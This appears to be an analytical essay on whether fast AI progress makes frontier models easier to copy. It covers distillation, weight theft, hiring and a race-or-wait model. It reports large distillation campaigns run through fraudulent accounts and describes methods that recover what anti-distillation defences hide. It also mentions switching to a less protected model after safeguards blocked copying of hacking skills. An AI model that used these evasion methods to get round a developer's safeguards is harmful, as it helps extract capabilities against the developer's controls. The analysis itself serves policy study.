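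Gundlach and colleagues estimate that improvements in methods from 2012 to 2023 together cut the compute needed for a frontier training run in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, by a factor of 3,360. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, the reduction might be only 20-fold. On average, then, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the reduction by about 2.3.

If a rich lab with that 2023 budget and a poor lab with a tenth of it both switch from the 2012 methods to the 2023 ones, the rich lab's training run achieves what would have taken 3,360 times as much compute under the old methods. For the poor lab, the figure is about 1,450 times. The rich lab's lead in effective compute therefore grows from 10 times to 23 times. By this measure, the poor lab is further behind even though it has copied everything, but it could still match the rich lab's model by spending ten times as much.

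These figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test methods introduced after 2023. If the pattern holds, it also affects who discovers new ideas. An idea that helps only in large training runs looks unimpressive in a small experiment, so a lab with little compute may discard it. But once a leader has shown that the idea works, the follower at least knows what to try.

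Better data, by contrast, may help developers with small budgets most, provided that someone publishes it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ operations, the newer datasets cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and the newer designs by a factor of 3.7. The greater benefit to small developers depends on Patel and Han's suspicion that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to absorb almost anything.

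### Where recent progress has come from

Ideas have probably contributed at least as much as compute to recent AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, from about threefold a year for the first stage of training to tenfold a year for the whole process. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates about sixfold. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If a leading developer's training compute grew at that rate, ideas would account for between half and two-thirds of the growth in its effective compute. This split is partly artificial, though, because some ideas would have helped much less without the extra compute.

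Figures from Anthropic suggest that the share from ideas is larger. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, which Kaplan credits to rapid progress in algorithms. GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ in 2023. Radar Digital also reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, so most of the improvement must have come from what Anthropic did after that stage.

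These numbers seem to be good news for imitators. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, argues that if frontier models need so little compute, governments will find it harder to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large data centres. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, not all, so the strongest could have used more compute.

Even when a final training run is cheap, finding the ideas behind it can be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and unreleased models. A rival that obtained the complete recipe could skip most of that work, which is the strongest reason to think that idea-driven progress is easy to copy. But rivals don't seem to get complete recipes, since Epoch AI finds that two Chinese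 developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, also use much more compute on experiments than on final runs.

Leaks also benefit the leaders, who can read open-weight developers' papers and hire those developers' researchers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold disadvantage, even with several-fold savings from distillation.

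### When AI does the research

If AI systems do the research, a developer can turn compute directly into ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI speeds up this research. A more efficient system does more research on the same chips, and a more capable one takes over tasks that only humans could do before.

Suppose a leader has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, and a follower has enough to run 1,000. The leader's copies discover how to run each copy on half as much compute, and the leader keeps the method secret. The leader can now run 20 times as many copies as the follower with only ten times as many chips, and the larger workforce finds the next improvement sooner. If the follower learned the method at once, it could run 2,000 copies and the ratio of copies would return to ten. A leader's advantage can therefore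 compound while the ratio of compute stays fixed, but only if some of its discoveries stay secret.

How far the advantage grows depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. The basic model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) allows a rough calculation, if we assume that AI does all the research, nothing leaks and a shortage of experiments never holds research back. If *r* is below 1, the ratio between the two developers' algorithmic efficiency eventually settles at the compute ratio raised to the power *r*/(1 − *r*). With ten times the compute and an *r* of 0.5, the leader ends up with algorithms ten times as efficient. If *r* stays above 1, the ratio grows without limit. The leader therefore becomes impossible to catch under the same condition that makes progress accelerate, which is the reverse of what the simple argument predicts.

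The assumption about experiments may well be wrong. AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. If careful thinking can replace experiments, a loop of self-improvement could run for a long time on a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, these systems will soon be waiting for experimental results, no matter how many systems there are.

Whitfill and Wu tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute from how much compute the companies used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. The elasticity is above 1 if labor and compute can easily replace each other and zero if they can't replace each other at all. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means that compute need not stop the loop. But experiments need more compute as models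 grow, and when they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate fell to about zero.

The answer depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models, and the data can't settle that. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. The later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's compute went to experiments and unreleased models casts doubt on that assumption. Ideas whose benefits depend on scale favor the pessimistic answer, because researchers have to test them in large models.

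Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks such algorithms are only a small obstacle to an explosion. Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, accepts that estimates of *r* from years when compute was growing are too high, because ideas became more valuable as training runs grew. In an explosion driven by software alone, compute would be nearly constant. But developers probably compare each new model with the previous year's methods, which leaves little time for this bias to build up. In Davidson's invented example, a company finds new methods 3.3 times as efficient when it measures them at the new scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the old one. Correcting for even that difference would lower *r* by about a quarter, which would take an estimate of 1.2 below the threshold for acceleration, but not an estimate of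 1.9.

People still do part of the research, and the loop seems too weak for now to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point gained on Epoch's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent, and it has been rising.

The best evidence from inside a leading developer is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its main finding, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*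 (2026) puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute as its researchers became more productive. If Tadepalli is right, a follower that obtained equally good AI researchers but no extra chips would speed up much less than Anthropic did.

Another reading is that Anthropic was catching up. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist attributes the frontier's speedup in late 2024 to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply began large-scale training for reasoning a year after OpenAI. If so, its acceleration shows an idea spreading rather than AI extending a lead. Outsiders can't easily tell, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information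 that could accelerate other AI developers".

### When fast progress makes copying easier

The table sets out how different sources of fast progress would affect copying, if nothing else changed.

| What makes progress fast | Effect on copying |
|---|---|
| Ideas that rivals soon learn and can use at any scale | Easier |
| Ideas that rivals soon learn but that need very large training runs | Easier for rivals with enough compute, harder for the rest |
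| Ideas that people discover and the leader keeps secret | Harder until rivals rediscover them or hire someone who knows them |
| Ideas that AI discovers on the leader's chips and the leader keeps secret | Harder, and increasingly so |
| Cheaper chips | Easier if rivals can buy them |
| Higher spending on chips by the leader | Harder unless rivals can match it |

The simple argument describes the first row, which described AI fairly well when Google published the transformer. A takeoff would probably look more like the fourth row, because the developers best placed to automate their research already have the most compute and publish little about their methods. So fast progress from ideas is poor evidence that copying will be easy, even if the two went together in the past.

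How quickly the case in the fourth row would produce a decisive lead depends on how long secrets last, which has rarely been measured. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI did. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic, a much richer company, took about a year to exploit the same idea fully. At the pace of AI progress so far, four months is a short lead, but a leader whose research was accelerating could make several further discoveries in that time.

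## Does fast progress make distillation and other copying easier?

Fast progress probably makes released models easier to copy, but it also gives leading developers more reason to withhold their best models. Gan's model and the Nelson and Phelps model leave out both effects because they hold the diffusion rate constant however fast the frontier moves. Whether the rate stays constant in practice depends on how followers copy and how much leaders let them see.

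A follower can copy in at least five ways. These methods have different requirements, and some don't work on a model that its developer has kept private.

| Channel | What the copier needs | Does it work on an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The model's answers, and compute to train on them | No |
| Rebuilding a published or rumoured method | A hint of what works, skilled researchers and compute for experiments | Only if word gets out |
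| Hiring staff | Money, and people willing to move | Yes |
| Downloading open weights | Chips to run the model | No |
| Stealing weights | A way into the developer's systems, and chips to run the model | Yes |

Copiers can also combine these channels. If one company distils a closed model and publishes the result with open weights, its competitors can download the distilled model for free, without needing thousands of accounts to collect the closed model's outputs themselves.

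### How distillation works today

In the original version of distillation, from 2015, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough for this, so copiers send the teacher many problems, collect its answers and, where they can, its reasoning, and train the student to produce the same text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes such machine-written training data as perhaps the most useful everyday tool for improving models, in both the United States and China.

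The teacher's answers usually give the student only a starting point. The student then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute at this stage, and a copier can't avoid that by collecting more text from the teacher, because the attempts have to be the student's own.

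The teacher can still help by writing problems and grading answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude do this grading. But a teacher isn't essential even at the start. DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model with reinforcement learning alone, and the model learned to reason without worked examples, though less efficiently.

### What distillation yields

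DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest public example, because DeepSeek distilled it into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
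| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student comes close to R1 on all three tests. The smallest reaches 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME, which is harder. How close a copy seems to the original can therefore depend on the difficulty of the test.

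The saving in compute also varies with the test. To reach the students' scores without distillation, a developer would need several times as much compute for GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more for MATH. Neither figure is a good measure of general ability. For a broader measure, Epoch AI looks at Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of the method, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which is less than the tenfold saving that poorer developers would need.

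Cutting the compute needed several-fold still saves a follower a lot of time. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of three, its effective disadvantage falls from tenfold to 3.3-fold. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and both sides share the improvements, the follower then reaches the leader's present level in eight months instead of 15. If the same sixfold improvement took only six months, the wait with distillation would fall to four months. As with other shared ideas, though, the leader would still be 3.3 times ahead in effective compute.

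### How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives higher figures for the summer.

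| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
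| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Better detection could explain part of the increase. The exchanges also differ in kind. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest official claim. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. It says the campaigns began by late 2024 and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

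The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions.

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial. He estimates in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude by February, enough to improve the later stages of training meaningfully. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. At Lambert's rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, though, DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion is enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. DeepSeek's total is therefore not obviously negligible, although the company used some of the exchanges for grading and answers to politically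 sensitive questions.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that DeepSeek's models were among China's best even though Anthropic had detected little distillation by the company. The September report weakens this argument, since Anthropic detected about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as it had reported in February. But DeepSeek V4 Pro was released in April, before that traffic, so the traffic can't explain how good the model was.

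The technology blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs, gives another reason to expect a limited effect. It argues that start-ups distil because they lack good training data, while labs inside large companies have less need to because they can use data from the rest of the business. Yet the biggest distillation campaign Anthropic has reported came from Alibaba, one of those large companies. Either Alibaba's own data is a poor substitute for Claude's answers, or companies distil even when they could manage without it.

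The timing of China's progress suggests that distillation isn't its main cause. On Epoch's index, the best Chinese model was three points behind the US frontier in May 2024, before the campaigns that the US agencies describe. In 2026, with distillation on a much larger scale, the gap was between five and eight points. It might have been wider without distillation, because the frontier was also moving faster. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, acknowledges that benchmark scores can't separate China's own engineering progress from its gains from distillation.

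AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents describing increasingly sophisticated ways to train on US models' output. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The evidence fits the second view better, though a controlled comparison would help. Anthropic says its own experiments found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gives no numbers.

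### When the teacher is too good for the student

Faster progress supplies better teacher models for distillation, but a better teacher doesn't always produce a better student model. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. For a given student, improving the teacher helped up to a point and then made the student worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

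In the formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results, the student's error in predicting text is the teacher's error plus the student's error in imitating the teacher. As the teacher improves, its error falls, but it becomes harder to imitate. Once the teacher is too far beyond what the student could have learned from ordinary text, the added difficulty outweighs the improvement. That point depends on the student's size and how much training it gets.

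Their students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which a company copying Claude can't see. Later experiments with worked solutions have mixed results. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often did worse than one with 32 billion. Students also tended to learn less from teachers in unrelated model families, perhaps because the style of reasoning was unfamiliar. But *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that when one teacher is much better than another, students usually do better with the stronger one, despite the capacity gap.

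In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) think the problem grows as teachers become more sophisticated. Their method improves results by adjusting the teacher to suit the student. A company can do that when it distils its own models, but a competitor that only sees the teacher's answers can't.

Distillation may also make students more reliable rather than give them new abilities. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tests a method in which the teacher guides the student through its own attempts. In all 27 comparisons, the distilled student solved fewer problems in one attempt than the original student could solve in many. Most of the improvement came from problems that the original student could already solve some of the time.

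These experiments mostly use small students, and models such as Kimi K3 are far larger, so Chinese developers' models can probably learn a great deal from today's US models. A follower can also choose a weaker teacher if the strongest one doesn't help. The capacity gap therefore limits what a follower gains from faster progress at the frontier, but it shouldn't leave the follower worse off than before.

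A limit on how fast a follower can copy could still change the outcome of a takeoff. Economists use "absorptive capacity" for the skill and equipment a follower needs to use others' discoveries. In Gan's model, a follower always copies faster the further behind it is. In the earlier example, a leader gaining 1.0 point a month ended up eight points ahead of a follower that gained 0.2 points from its own research and 0.8 from copying. If the follower can absorb at most 0.6 points a month, the gap keeps growing by 0.2 points a month. At the leader's original speed of 0.5 points a month, the limit makes no difference, because the follower only has to copy 0.3. A follower could therefore keep up for years and then fall steadily behind once the frontier moves fast enough.

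### Rebuilding methods and hiring the people who know them

Just hearing about a breakthrough can help a developer that tries to rebuild it without the original model. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab shows that something is possible, others put effort into doing it too. Faster progress provides more of these demonstrations and can help followers avoid dead ends.

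However, rebuilding takes time even when a follower knows exactly what to do. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long a new training run might take. The frontier now gains about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, or about 3.5 points in three months. At three times that rate, it would gain about 10.5. The minimum lag would still be three months, but the gap in points would triple, much as Kokotajlo assumed. A follower that also had to work out the method would need longer. Some methods work better with more compute, which a follower may not have.

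Hiring is quicker if the right people are willing to move. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. Researchers sometimes leave rich labs for poorer ones, but many go the other way, so hiring also helps the leader.

When AI progresses faster, what a recruit from a leading lab knows goes out of date sooner. If progress were three times as fast, someone who left a leading lab six months ago would be as far behind as someone who left 18 months ago is today. A recruit could still be very useful, particularly in helping a rival learn methods that the leader has kept secret. But if AI systems come to make most of the discoveries, each researcher may know a smaller share of what matters.

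### Downloading and stealing models

Open weights are the easiest thing to copy, because the developer gives them away. The copier needs chips to run the model but doesn't have to train it, and downloading it takes no longer when the frontier moves faster. The copier is as far behind the frontier as the best open model, a gap Epoch has put at three to four months on average. The gap depends on how willing developers are to publish, which changes often. Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek released R1, and Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, has moved toward closed ones.

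US companies also use this channel. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers are building products on Chinese open models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent by February 2026. Thinking Machines, a US start-up, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Chinese open models mainly help US companies that are behind the frontier, because the leaders already have better teacher models.

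Stealing a model's weights gives a copier much more than distillation does. Sokhansanj explains that a distiller sees only the model's answers, while a thief gets the model itself. A thief with enough chips could run it immediately, with all its abilities and no capacity gap.

A stolen copy of a model doesn't improve when the original developer builds a better one. When Kimi K3 came out, stealing the best US model would have immediately closed the 5.2-point gap on Epoch's index. If Chinese developers had then made no progress of their own, the gap would have reopened in about four and a half months at the present rate of US progress, or six weeks at three times that rate. It would have taken longer than that, because they would have kept working.

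During a takeoff, a stolen model could also do AI research for the thief. In the earlier example, a leader with ten times its follower's chips had 20 times as many AI researchers, because each one needed half as much compute as the follower's. If the follower stole the improved model, the ratio would return to ten. Theft could therefore remove a lead in algorithms that had taken months to build, but not the lead in chips. When the frontier moves faster, a stolen model is more valuable on the day of the theft, but its value fades sooner unless the thief has enough compute to continue the research.

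### Does AI make copying itself cheaper?

AI has already made some kinds of software much easier to copy. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a task that used to take volunteer teams years (404 Media, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). The work suits AI agents because they can automatically check the result against the original, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*.

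Reproducing a research paper is similar when the paper gives clear results. An agent can write the code, run the experiment and compare its results with the published ones. This works best when each attempt is cheap and the paper describes the method fully.

A frontier model's abilities, by contrast, come from weights that a training run produces, so an agent can't copy them by recovering source code from the model's answers. A copier can compare its model with the original on thousands of questions, but a wrong answer doesn't show which part of the training to change. Each full attempt may also take months and a great deal of compute. Better agents reduce the labour involved, but the copier still needs chips to train the model.

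Agents can nevertheless rebuild much of the software around a model. According to Anthropic, three Chinese companies that were trying to copy Claude also used it to help with their research. Alibaba used it to help develop training infrastructure, practice environments for reinforcement learning, and new model designs. SenseTime had it write distillation software and start and monitor training runs. Zhipu used it to score and filter training data.

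AI assistance makes a follower's researchers more productive, but it does the same for the leader's. A leader with more chips can run more AI agents and test more of their ideas. AI assistance therefore favours followers only where copying needs less compute than discovery. This is probably true of training software and data pipelines, which a follower can test on a small scale. The advantage is doubtful for methods that work only in very large training runs.

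Which AI each side has also matters. If the leader and follower use the same public model, the follower at least gets equally good help. If the leader keeps a much better AI researcher to itself, AI will speed up discovery more than it speeds up copying.

### How leaders make copying harder

Developers can hide a model's reasoning, block suspicious requests, close accounts or refuse to release a model. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning and can ask suspicious users to prove their identity. But the large campaigns in the summer came after Anthropic announced stronger defences in February. Anthropic says one reseller controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those the company closed.

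Copiers also react quickly to new releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. More frequent releases would therefore give copiers newer models to copy almost immediately, although they would still need time to train their own models.

Another defence is to make answers less useful for training without making them much worse for ordinary customers. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) shows, in experiments with teachers of 8 billion and 12 billion parameters, that developers can tune a teacher to be either easier to distil or "undistillable". The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers.

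Determined copiers can recover much of what these defences take away. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on two sets of mathematics problems. Earlier evaluations had assumed that students would train on every answer equally. Students that gave more weight to the most useful answers scored about 50 percent higher, even against the best defences. Allouah and colleagues consider this a lower bound on the leakage, because a real copier could also ask new questions. They also found that students can learn from summaries of a model's reasoning. Defences can also slow the teacher down. On one of the tests, the leading defence made it take 2.9 times as long to answer, and the researchers' own defence made it take 1.6 times as long.

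Copiers can also switch to a less protected model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable 5's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's best model. One developer's safeguards therefore achieve much less if its competitors sell a model that is almost as good but less protected.

Even defences that worked everywhere might only delay Chinese developers. Interconnected argues that China could build an industry of human experts who write and grade training data, as US companies have done. That would cost more and take time, but it is much easier than making advanced chips.

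The most effective defence is to withhold the model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't open it to the general public. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil it or its successor, Mythos 5. But withholding a model doesn't stop copiers from training on weaker ones. According to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Anthropic warned in its letter to the senators that distillation would help China reach Mythos Preview's capabilities sooner.

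Anthropic also closed much of the gap between its restricted and public models within months. SCSP gives Claude Fable 5, which was publicly available by mid-July, a score of 163 on Epoch's index, compared with the estimated 161 for Mythos Preview. So copiers had to wait at most 14 weeks after Mythos Preview was announced for a public model of about the same general ability. The delay was probably longer for hacking, because Fable 5 has stronger safeguards there.

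At the current pace, the frontier gains nearly four points in 14 weeks. If it moved three times as fast, the same delay would leave the public more than 11 points behind what developers have, even if developers became no more secretive.

### Released and unreleased models

For released models, the forces that make copying easier are probably stronger than those that make it harder. Better models are usually better teachers, copiers can start on the day of release, and agents help them build the software they need. Defences make copying harder, but none has stopped the large campaigns. Copied models can be good as well as cheap. In April 2026 the White House said that covertly distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replies that this is no longer consistently true and gives the hacking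 ability of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as an example.

Easier copying doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between leader and follower. In Gan's model, if the leader's speed doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 points a month while the follower's own research stays at 0.2, the diffusion rate has to rise from 10 percent a month to about 27 percent to keep the gap at three points. The evidence on distillation doesn't suggest such a large increase, and a follower that is short of compute may be unable to use what it collects.

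Keeping a model unreleased hinders copiers much more than other factors help them. Followers can't distil the model or download its weights, so they have to rely on rumours, new staff or theft. Theft is the main exception, because a single successful theft could give a follower the whole model.

The leader decides which of these situations its followers are in. Selling access brings in money, and Lambert expects no leading lab to stop soon. A company with a close competitor may lose customers if it delays releasing a model. But if a model can greatly speed up AI research, using it privately may be worth more than selling it, and a company that is far ahead risks less by delaying release. Copying can therefore get easier during ordinary commercial progress, but a takeoff driven by automated research would probably make the newest models harder to copy.

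## When does it pay a rival to race, and when to wait and copy?

A rival does better to race when it would lose more by being behind than by racing, and it has a good enough chance of winning. It may race even when copying is easy, because how much it loses by being behind also depends on how fast AI is advancing.

### What waiting costs

Suppose a breakthrough costs *C* to develop. A rival can pay *C* and race, or let the leader succeed and then copy the result. Copying costs a fraction *k* of *C*, and the rival also loses *l* for each of the *L* months it spends behind, perhaps through lost sales or weaker defences. If the rival is sure that racing would succeed, it should race when *kC* + *lL* exceeds *C*.

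Suppose racing costs *C* = 100, copying costs a fraction *k* = 0.2 of that, and the rival loses *l* = 10 for each of the *L* = 6 months it is behind. Waiting then costs 20 + 60 = 80, so the rival waits. If copying takes 12 months, waiting costs 140 and the rival races. Waiting also costs 140 if copying still takes six months but each month behind costs 20. A faster takeoff can therefore trigger racing even when copying remains quick and cheap, because each month behind matters more when AI is advancing quickly.

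This can happen even if a faster frontier shortens the lag. In the earlier example, the leader sped up from one point a month to three, and the follower's lag fell from six months to four. If being a month behind costs 10 when the leader gains one point a month, it presumably costs about 30 when the leader gains three. Waiting then costs 20 + 4 × 30, again 140.

Another assumption of the model is that the losses end once the rival has its copy. A government that believes in a "decisive strategic advantage" would disagree. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance that falling behind, even for six months, leads to permanent subordination, which it counts as a loss of 1,000. That adds 100 to the expected loss from waiting, for a total of 180. Such a government would race even if it expected to copy quickly and cheaply.

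### A rival that might lose

Racing can also fail. Let *p* be the chance that it succeeds, and suppose a rival that fails then copies. Racing costs *C* + (1 − *p*)(*kC* + *lL*) on average, which is less than the cost of waiting only if *p*(*kC* + *lL*) is greater than *C*. When waiting costs 140, the rival needs a chance of success above 71 percent. The table gives the minimum chance in other cases, with *C* and *k* unchanged.

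| Months needed to copy | Chance of success needed if a month behind costs 10 | Chance needed if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Racing never pays | 71% |
| 9 | 91% | 50% |
| 12 | 71% | 38% |
| 24 | 38% | 20% |

When copying is harder, racing is worthwhile for a rival even with a lower chance of winning. But whatever makes copying harder may also reduce that chance. Suppose a rival loses 10 for each month it is behind, and export controls on chips lengthen the time it needs to copy from nine months to 24 and cut its chance of winning from 95 percent to 30. Before the controls, it would have raced. Now it waits, an effect economists call discouragement, even though its loss from waiting has more than doubled.

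When AI is hard to copy, a rival may have more reason to race or less, depending on what makes copying hard. If the leader keeps its methods secret, the rival can't copy them but can still do its own research, so it has more reason to race. A shortage of chips, which export controls can cause, hampers both copying and research, so it can discourage racing. The usual view that rivals race more when copying is hard is therefore more convincing for secrecy than for export controls.

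*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds something similar in a model of states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the laggard isn't very capable, or the two states are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

A leader can also bargain with a rival to stay out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, from the same centre, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides keep the bargain without outside enforcement. In the race-or-wait model, shared discoveries worth 40 to the rival would reduce what it loses by waiting from 140 to 100, so it would no longer gain by racing.

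### How cheap imitation has been

Copying at a fifth of the original cost would be cheap by the standards of older industries. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) measured what it cost firms to copy one another's products legally, using data on 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitators spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator on average and took about 70 percent as long, according to a later summary in *R&D and Innovation* (Mansfield, 1984).

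With *k* = 0.65 and the other original numbers, the loss from waiting is 125 instead of 80, so a rival sure of success would race. It would wait only if it could copy within three and a half months, compared with eight months when *k* is 0.2.

Mansfield's figures include factories, equipment and the cost of launching the product, which an imitator has to pay for much as the innovator did. Copying costs probably vary more in AI. A complete recipe for a model would save a copier most of the research, but running the model for millions of users would still take data centres, which cost a copier about as much as they cost anyone else. So *k* could be very low for a rival that wants one working copy of a model and much higher for one that wants to use it across a whole economy.

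Patents did little to stop imitation. Competitors copied about 60 percent of the patented products in the sample within four years. Firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of copying by less than 20 percent for 23 of 33 products and had at least doubled it for six. Patents mattered most for drugs. Mansfield found that firms routinely introduced new products even though others could copy them for two-thirds of the original cost or less, so firms don't always wait when copying is cheap.

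Some rivals are also better at copying than others. *The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation* compares about 200 Japanese and American firms. The Japanese firms had great advantages when an innovation was based on technology from outside the firm, but apparently none when it was based on their own. Such a rival has a low *k* and no particular advantage in a race, so it would have more reason than most to wait.

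### Why a copier needs its own research

How easily a rival can copy depends on what it already knows, but the model so far treats copying as always available and equally easy. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to use outside discoveries, depends largely on related knowledge it already has, much of which comes from its own research. They compare this to students learning the programming language LISP. Students who already knew Pascal learned it much more effectively than those who had never programmed, partly because they better understood what the programming concepts meant.

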